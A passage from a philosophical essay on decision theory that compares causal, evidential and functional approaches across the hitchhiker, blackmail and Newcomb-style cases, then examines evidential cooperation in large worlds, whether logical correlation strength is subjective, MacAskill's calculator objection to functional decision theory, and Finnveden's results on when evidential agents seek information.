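If the driver occasionally makes mistakes, the man could either pay or not pay once he is in town. Under options 1 and 3, he remembers that he has been rescued. Paying leaves him with 999 and not paying with 1,000, so he doesn't pay. A good driver foresees this and leaves him in the desert. Under options 2 and 4, he forgets that he is in town. Paying is then worth about 999 and not paying is worth almost nothing, so he pays. Cutting the arrows doesn't change his choice in either case.

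For the proof about death and the $10, the essay gives verdicts for two of the options. The agent burns the money under option 4 and keeps it under option 2. These verdicts fit a graph in which some upstream fact explains both whether the agent burns the money and whether it dies. Cutting the arrow into the decision removes the connection between burning the money and dying, so the agent also keeps the money under option 1, but burns it under option 3.

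The graph could also treat the proved sentence, "exactly one of these will happen", as a separate fact downstream of both the burning and the death, just as the blackmailer's letter is downstream of both the decision and the termites. An agent using option 2 or 4 would then disregard the sentence and keep the money, while an agent using option 1 or 3 would take it into account and burn the money.

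| | Hitchhiker in town | Blackmail letter | Proof, with a shared upstream fact | Proof, as a downstream fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option 1 | Doesn't pay | Pays | Keeps the $10 | Burns it |
| Option 2 | Pays | Refuses | Keeps the $10 | Keeps the $10 |
| Option 3 | Doesn't pay | Pays | Burns it | Burns it |
| Option 4 | Pays | Refuses | Burns it | Keeps the $10 |

Option 4 is the evidential counterpart of option 2, but it still needs arrows, because the agent has to know what is downstream to forget it. An evidential agent that ignored all its observations and chose a policy would need no arrows, and would pay the driver and refuse the blackmailer. The essay argues for wanting more than this because a decision theory should give the right answer for the right reason. A reader objected that the essay then judges the theories mostly by whether their verdicts seem right.

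Options 2 and 4 also differ over the two programs that share a routine for classifying games. Option 2 cuts the arrow from the routine and defects, while option 4 keeps it and cooperates. The essay suggests that option 4 is also more likely to cooperate with distant agents whose choices merely correlate with its own. The author is unsure which option is better.

### What an experiment could decide

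An experimenter could build most of these situations out of programs, using hidden preferences in place of the lesion and a predictor that reads code. She could then assign decision rules to the programs at random and compare their earnings. Among programs that enjoy smoking, those that smoke would earn more than those that refrain. Shooting the despot would be worth 2 on average, and refusing the blackmailer would earn more than paying him.

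These are the functional theorist's verdicts, but a committed evidential theorist needn't accept the test. Random assignment breaks the link between the choice and the lesion, and the two sides disagree about whether the agent should imagine that link broken. A homeowner holding the letter could also insist on comparing only people who received it, and among them the payers do far better. The experiment supplies both comparisons but doesn't show which one she should use. It also wouldn't distinguish FDT from an evidential theory that chooses policies in advance, since she would refuse to pay under either.

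The case of the proof is harder to build. If the experimenter's program destroys the agent whenever it calculates that the agent won't burn the money, then burning is upstream of survival after all. If a hidden constant determines both, then the constant, rather than the agent's reasoning, controls the act. The experimenter could describe the case to an agent and record its answer, but she would learn only which theory the agent follows. The verdict rests on intuition, and the essay's author is very uncertain whether his own intuitions are evidential or directional. He also takes no position on the smoking lesion, partly because EDT may not be specified well enough to determine whether an EDT agent would smoke. The answer may depend on whether the agent knows its own algorithm and which part of that algorithm it identifies with.

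An experimenter could run the two programs with a shared routine and count the winnings, but as with the twins, the result would depend on whether the experimenter assigned a rule to one program or to both.

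## Is there a correct strength of dependence, and does further thought reveal it?

Some people think they should cooperate with agents they will never meet, though nobody can count the winnings in such cases, as an experimenter can with two programs in a laboratory. *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* traces the idea to Oesterheld's *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (2017). The universe may be so large that it contains many agents who reason much as a given person does. If she does something they value, this is evidence that they do things she values.

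According to *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds: Potential Objections & FAQ*, the proposal combines two ideas that seem to have little practical importance separately. Many people believe the universe is vast but ignore most of it because they can't affect it. Many also believe they should cooperate with a near-twin but rarely or never meet one. The ideas matter together because a large enough universe may have near-twins everywhere.

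Suppose Mira wants people everywhere to hear good music, and a stranger in a distant galaxy wants old forests preserved everywhere. Mira can protect a forest on Earth at a cost of 1. The stranger can do something for music that is worth 100 to her. As before, *p* is the probability that the stranger helps if she does, and *q* the probability that the stranger helps if she doesn't. Helping is worth it only if

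100 × (p − q) > 1

so the gap between *p* and *q* has to exceed 0.01. Mira asks two advisers. Omar puts the gap at 0.05, so she can expect to gain 4 by helping. Petra puts it at 0.001, so she can expect to lose 0.9.

Omar's reason is that the stranger faces the same kind of choice and has the same considerations to weigh. Petra can appeal to a model of decision-making in which agents are plausibly much more correlated with those who share their values, which *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding* sketches (DiGiovanni, 2025). If Mira protects forests, her choice would then be evidence mainly that other music lovers do too, which gains music nothing. *Why I think ECL shouldn't make you update your cause prio* accepts the argument for cooperation in theory but doubts that it should change anyone's behaviour. Mira would need to know that she has counterparts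 with different values, what they value, how common each set of values is among them, and what she could do about it.

Even if she knew all this, she would still need the gap, and she can't learn it from results because she will never see what the stranger did. If she trusts her advisers equally, she could average their numbers to get 0.0255, which gives her an expected gain of 1.55 from helping. She should help as long as she gives Omar's number more than about an 18% chance of being right. But this calculation assumes that the gap has a correct value.

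### Forecasts that nobody can check

One argument against that assumption begins with how Mira would arrive at such numbers. Suppose she and the stranger were both programs, and she could read the code of each but had no time to run either. If she noticed that the two had a similar overall structure, or that the same training method produced them, she would think it more likely that their outputs match. So *p* and *q* are her beliefs about two situations, only one of which will arise, because her program returns only one answer.

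Some counterfactual questions have answers that anyone could calculate. A physicist can find out what would happen under a different law of gravity by changing the law and working through the equations. But no such calculation can show whether Fermat's Last Theorem, a proved result about whole numbers, would still be true if the second digit of π were 9, because any calculation would use the arithmetic that the supposition contradicts. Mira could hold part of arithmetic fixed and let the rest vary, but the answer would depend on which part she held fixed, and she would have no basis for calling one choice correct.

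Suppose Omar and Petra both think the stranger will help with probability 0.35 if Mira helps. If she doesn't, Omar puts the probability at 0.30 and Petra puts it at 0.349. If Mira helps, even a messenger from the distant galaxy couldn't settle their dispute, because the news would be evidence only about the probability they agree on. If she doesn't help, the news would be evidence about the probability they dispute, but a single observation hardly distinguishes 0.30 from 0.349.

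Reasoners who are good at predicting what programs do should come to agree about outputs they can check, but they have much less reason to agree about what would follow from acts that nobody takes. On this argument, the strength of a logical correlation is subjective in a way that mathematics isn't. Two agents can make equally good predictions and still disagree about the correlation without either making an identifiable mistake.

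This can prevent cooperation that both sides want. Suppose Alice and Bob can read each other's code, and Alice is considering a commitment that she hopes will encourage Bob to cooperate. Her rules of thumb about programs suggest that Bob would react badly, so she doesn't make it. Bob's rules of thumb suggest that he would have cooperated. Since Alice never makes the commitment, neither prediction is tested, and the same thing can happen the next time they meet.

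Two logical inductors could stay in this position forever unless they explored, as can happen with other acts that an agent never takes. Exploring wouldn't help Mira, because she never sees the result.

Talking might not help either. Suppose Alice's program prints "If you say coconut, I will cooperate." Bob now knows for certain that it prints this, but he still has to judge what it would do if he said "coconut" and if he said "banana", and his rules of thumb may give different answers from hers. People manage to coordinate through language, but they learned it from each other and have similar brains.

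The argument is weaker if good reasoners all end up with the same rules of thumb. Before Mira decides, nobody knows which of the two conditional forecasts will be tested, so her advisers use the same rules for both. Over time, reasoners will drop rules that often fail. If a small set of rules turns out to be best for predicting all kinds of programs, every sufficiently capable reasoner might find it. People already agree about some cases, such as an almost exact copy. But as programs become more complicated, the number of ways they might interact can grow much faster than the number of observations, so a smaller share of anyone's conditional beliefs would ever be tested.

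### Testing the methods instead of the answers

One proposal for settling such disputes is compatible with most of this argument. Omar and Petra can't check their numbers for Mira's case, but they can test the methods behind them. Each could apply their method to thousands of unrelated mathematical questions that someone can eventually answer. If Petra's forecasts are more accurate, that is some reason to trust her 0.001.

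If the two advisers were logical inductors, they could take the traders that had made the most money in each market and combine their bets. But a trader may have become rich only because its competitors were poor forecasters. A more thorough method would be to run one market from the beginning, with all the traders from both and every theorem that either had seen. Each trader would start with the average of the amounts it was given in the two original markets. This would take far more computation, and the first method should lose little if the two markets had specialised in unrelated parts of mathematics.

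The proposal relies on skill at questions that have answers carrying over to suppositions that don't. Someone could forecast single programs very well but still be poor at judging how two programs vary together. A better test would use pairs of programs by different writers and have the forecaster estimate how likely one is to help given what the other does. If programs help about 30% of the time, it would take roughly 3,000 pairs in which the other program helps, and 3,000 in which it doesn't, to reliably distinguish a 0.05 difference in the rate of helping from a 0.001 difference.

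For a large collection of pairs, then, the gap is a measurable fact. Omar and Petra could agree on it and still disagree about Mira, because one thinks she and the stranger resemble those pairs and the other doesn't. The same difficulty arose for agents that learn from past results.

Researchers could look for convergence by training forecasters in different ways until all of them predicted program outputs equally well, then comparing the gaps they assign to new pairs. If the gaps drew closer together as the forecasters improved, this would suggest that Omar and Petra have something to discover. If equally skilled forecasters continued to disagree, this would favour the view that the correlation is subjective.

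### Which function a calculator computes

If Mira follows EDT, she needs to know only *p* and *q*, but if she follows FDT, she also needs to know whether the stranger's choice depends on the function that produces her own. MacAskill (2019) argues in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* that there is no fact about which physical systems are running the same algorithm.

He compares an ordinary calculator with one from a foreign country that shows a minus sign exactly when the ordinary one doesn't. For 6288 + 1048, the ordinary calculator shows 7336 and the foreign one shows −7336. If the minus sign means the same thing in both countries, the foreign calculator works out the sum and then reverses its sign, so the two run different algorithms. If people in the foreign country use the sign to mark positive numbers, the two run the same algorithm and differ only in notation. Nothing inside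 the machines determines which description is right.

According to MacAskill, the same is true of a predictor who simulates the agent. Her computer runs the agent's algorithm under one interpretation of its symbols and a different algorithm under another, so the agent should one-box under the first and two-box under the second. He adds that most theories of physical computation allow a single process to run many algorithms at once. Some part of the US economy might happen to match the agent's decision procedure under a suitable translation. An FDT agent would then have to imagine the economy changing along with its choice of boxes.

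One reader of his essay replied that the two calculators are isomorphic, meaning that each state of one corresponds to a state of the other, and that this is all FDT needs. A simulation that answers "une boîte" instead of "one-box" is still a simulation of the agent. The agent can pair "one-box" with "une boîte" and "two-box" with "deux boîtes", and see that the first pair leads to more money. But by this standard the economy might also count as a simulation of the agent, since the two might be isomorphic under a strange enough translation.

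*Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026) restates MacAskill's objection and adds a puzzle. Suppose another player is psychologically identical to the agent until the two play a prisoner's dilemma, and then defects. If the agent also defects, the two seem to be running the same algorithm, so the agent should have cooperated. If the agent cooperates, the two seem to be running different algorithms, so the agent should have defected.

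A reader of that essay proposed that, for practical purposes, two systems run the same algorithm if knowing what one returns helps to work out what the other returns. The foreign calculator passes this test. The reader then described twins in a red room and a blue room, whose programs are written in languages that differ only in having capital and small letters swapped. Each twin can take the steps by which it would reach "cooperate", swap "red" with "blue" and capitals with small letters, and get valid steps by which the other reaches "cooperate". So it can prove that the two choices match without knowing what either will be.

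This test also seems to exclude the economy. Someone would probably have to work through the agent's decision procedure before finding a translation that matches the economy to it, so looking at the economy would save no effort. For the foreign calculator, one short rule translates every sum. An account of computation that made this difference precise, without anyone choosing how to read the symbols, would answer MacAskill's objection, while a proof that every such account depends on an arbitrary choice would support the objection.

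The reader conceded that the test works only for programs hard enough to run that a shortcut would be noticeable. Someone who already knows that 6288 + 1048 = 7336 learns nothing about one calculator from the other. Whether two systems count as the same therefore depends on what the person applying the test already knows and can easily work out, which brings back some of the subjectivity MacAskill complained about. One reader of MacAskill's essay was willing to accept this, since Bayesians already treat a decision problem's starting probabilities as subjective, but granted that more indeterminacy is worse than less.

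FDT also has to allow for weak dependence. MacAskill imagines a predictor who goes by nationality instead of eye colour, knowing only that Scots tend to one-box and the English tend to two-box. He thinks FDT would again recommend two-boxing. The same reader suggested that the predictor's statistics might depend partly on the agent's decision. Suppose a Scottish agent two-boxes because of a fairy tale that 10% of Scots heard as children. If the agent had one-boxed, perhaps that 10% would have one-boxed too, which would change the statistics slightly.

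MacAskill finds it implausible that advice should switch suddenly as a process is gradually altered from a simple physical cause into something more like a predictor. Several readers answered that every rule for choosing the best option has such switches. For example, a traveller changes her booking when one hotel's price gradually rises above another's. The advice to Mira also changes when the gap passes 0.01, but near that point, which advice she follows makes almost no difference. This reply works if the strength of dependence can vary smoothly, but not if two systems either run the same algorithm or don't, with nothing in between.

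### Learning too much

Suppose the correlation between Mira and the stranger has a definite strength, or that Mira has settled on a number. Thinking longer before she acts may not help her, even though she might expect it to. If she works out what the stranger will do, the correlation disappears, just as it does for an agent that computes its predictor's forecast before choosing. Helping then lowers her payoff by 1 and gives her no evidence about the stranger's choice, so she doesn't help. A stranger who thinks in the same way and for as long will probably stop helping too.

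The FAQ on evidential cooperation contrasts it with another kind of cooperation between distant agents, in which each side predicts the other and checks that it is cooperating. Learning a lot about one's partner is very useful in that kind of cooperation but seems to be harmful in evidential cooperation. The FAQ tentatively attributes this difference to the two cases involving learning different kinds of things.

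A simple model shows how much the kind of information matters. Suppose Mira thinks there is an even chance that the stranger uses exactly her method of reasoning and will do whatever she does. Otherwise, the stranger helps 30% of the time regardless. Then

p = 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.65

q = 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15

and the gap is 0.5. If Mira learns which method the stranger uses, the gap becomes either 1 or 0, each with probability 0.5, so on average it is still 0.5. If she instead learns whether the stranger helps, the gap is 0 whatever she finds out.

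Finnveden, in *When does EDT seek evidence about correlations?*, gives a general condition for the harmless kind of learning. He writes d(B|A) for what he calls A's acausal influence on B, which is the difference between *p* and *q* as A sees it. Let *x* and *y* be A's two possible acts, *x′* the act of B's that corresponds to *x*, and *e* a piece of evidence. If *e* is equally likely whichever act A takes, then

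P(e) × d(B|A, e) + P(not e) × d(B|A, not e) = P(x′ | x) − P(x′ | y) = d(B|A)

so learning about *e* may raise or lower the influence but leaves its average unchanged. B's own choice doesn't meet the condition, because it is more likely to be *x′* if A does *x*.

Finnveden's results depend on what he calls the "no prediction" assumption. Under this assumption, neither agent can affect what the other observes, apart from the other's own choice and its effects, and the agents are correlated only because they may be running similar algorithms. The assumption fits the case of Mira and the stranger but not Newcomb's problem, where Finnveden thinks the agent probably does care whether the predictor is accurate.

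### What an evidential agent would pay to know

In Finnveden's simplest case, Alice and Bob can each pay $1 to send the other $3. Each has an influence of 0.5 on the other if some fact *e* is true and 0.1 if it is false. They can each press a button to find out. Sending the money is worth

3 × 0.5 − 1 = $0.50 if *e* is true

3 × 0.1 − 1 = −$0.70 if *e* is false.

The value of the button depends on how likely they think *e* is. The amounts below leave out what it costs to press.

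| Probability that *e* is true | Always send | Look, and send only if *e* is true | Most the button is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −$0.46 | $0.10 | $0.10 |
| 0.5 | −$0.10 | $0.25 | $0.25 |
| 0.8 | $0.26 | $0.40 | $0.14 |

The alternative to looking is to send nothing at a probability of 0.2 or 0.5, and always to send at 0.8. In every row, Alice and Bob should press the button if it is cheap enough, which agrees with common sense. By the same reasoning, if Mira trusts Omar and Petra equally, she should pay up to 0.45 to find out which of them is right, provided the stranger has a similar opportunity to look.

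Something odder can happen if Alice and Bob start with different opinions. Suppose Alice gives *e* a probability of 0.1 and Bob gives it 0.5. If both look and send only when *e* is true, Alice expects to gain $0.05 and Bob $0.25. Now suppose that Alice still sends when *e* is true but Bob sends when it is false. Alice expects to gain

0.9 × 0.1 × $3 − 0.1 × $1 = $0.17

while Bob still expects $0.25. So they can do better by having Bob send money exactly when their influence on each other is weak. They are really betting on their disagreement, and at least one of them must have the wrong probability. Finnveden suspects that this requires them to have started from different prior beliefs and not just to have seen different evidence. If the argument for subjectivity is right, such disagreements may be common.

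The results are more surprising when influence runs in only one direction. In another of Finnveden's cases, Alice has an influence of 0.5 on Bob, Bob has the same influence on Carol, and Carol has it on Alice, with no influence in the other direction. Each can pay $1 to send $3 to either of the others. If Alice sends money to Bob, whom she influences, that is evidence that Bob sends money to Carol, which is worth nothing to Alice. If she sends it to Carol instead, that is evidence that Bob sends money to Alice, so she expects to gain 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50. By the same reasoning, each of them should help the person who can influence them.

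Such one-way influence can arise from what people have seen. Finnveden describes a circle in which each person learns whether their right-hand neighbour has helped before deciding whether to help. They have little influence on that neighbour, whose choice they already know, but may still have plenty on the neighbour to their left. Since only the left-hand neighbour can send them money, what they learned doesn't remove their reason to help.

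Finnveden then adds buttons that cost $0.10 each. Button *a* reveals whether Alice's influence on Bob is really 1 or 0, with an even chance of each. Buttons *b* and *c* do the same for Bob's influence on Carol and Carol's influence on Alice. Alice has three sensible policies:

- She can send money to Carol without pressing anything, for an expected gain of $0.50.
- She can press *a* and send money only if she can influence Bob. This halves what she expects to pay. But if Bob follows the corresponding policy, he sends her money only if he can influence Carol. She receives $3 only when both influences are real, which happens a quarter of the time. Her expected gain is $0.75 − $0.50 − $0.10 = $0.15.
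- She can press *c* and send money only if Carol can influence her. Bob's corresponding policy is to send her money only if she can influence him, and those are the only cases where her choice makes a difference to his. Her expected gain is $1.50 − $0.50 − $0.10 = $0.90.

So Alice should pay to find out who can influence her, but not to find out whom she can influence. Finnveden calls this "quite wild" and says he is still puzzled by it. He is somewhat reassured by the symmetrical case, where the two questions have the same answer.

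### Whose correlations count

An agent that gathers evidence also changes, and it may become correlated with different agents as a result. Finnveden asks which correlations an evidential agent would want its successor to act on. Suppose Alice and Bob each choose a program to play a prisoner's dilemma for them, in which a player can cooperate by paying $1 to send the other $10. The program can be one that always defects or an updateless one that acts on its own correlations. Alice thinks there is an even chance that Bob chooses the updateless program. If they both choose it, their programs will almost certainly make the same choice, so the expected gain from cooperating for an updateless program of Alice's would be 0.5 × $10 − $1 = $4.

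But Alice also thinks that her choice of program is no evidence about Bob's choice or what his program will do. To her, a program that cooperates just gives away $1, so she chooses the one that defects. Finnveden concludes that an evidential agent wants its successor to help those who could influence the original agent when it made its choice. The successor should keep gathering evidence about who they were but ignore what the original agent chose, because once that choice is known, nobody seems to have influenced it.

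If this is right, Mira needs to know how strong the correlation is now, before she thinks any further. Thinking longer can improve her estimate, even if it also changes how strongly her later self is correlated with the stranger. Finnveden doesn't know exactly what algorithm such a successor would run. He also points out that evidence can end cooperation without changing any correlation. Two agents may agree to help each other while each has an even chance of being the one with power, but once one of them learns that it has the power, it no longer has a reason to keep the deal.

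Finnveden offers two interpretations of what a button might reveal to Alice. It might reveal which of several algorithms Bob uses, which is ordinary empirical evidence. Or Alice might already know everything about both algorithms but be unsure how to turn that knowledge into a probability, in which case the button would reveal what she would conclude after reflection. Finnveden warns that this second uncertainty is logical or even philosophical, and is likely to cause strange problems.

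Mira is mostly in this second position. If the strength of correlation is subjective, her conclusion after reflection will depend on the methods she uses, and a different reasoner could press the same button and see a different answer. Reflection may also break the condition that keeps her average influence unchanged, because as she follows the stranger's reasoning to compare it with her own, she may start to see what the stranger will conclude.

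Forecasters could measure how serious this is with pairs of programs that they can eventually run. They would estimate the gap for each pair after a minute, an hour and a day of thought. If the individual estimates moved apart while their average stayed the same, further thought would work like Finnveden's buttons, and Mira would have reason to continue. If the average shrank steadily towards zero, she would do better to choose early.
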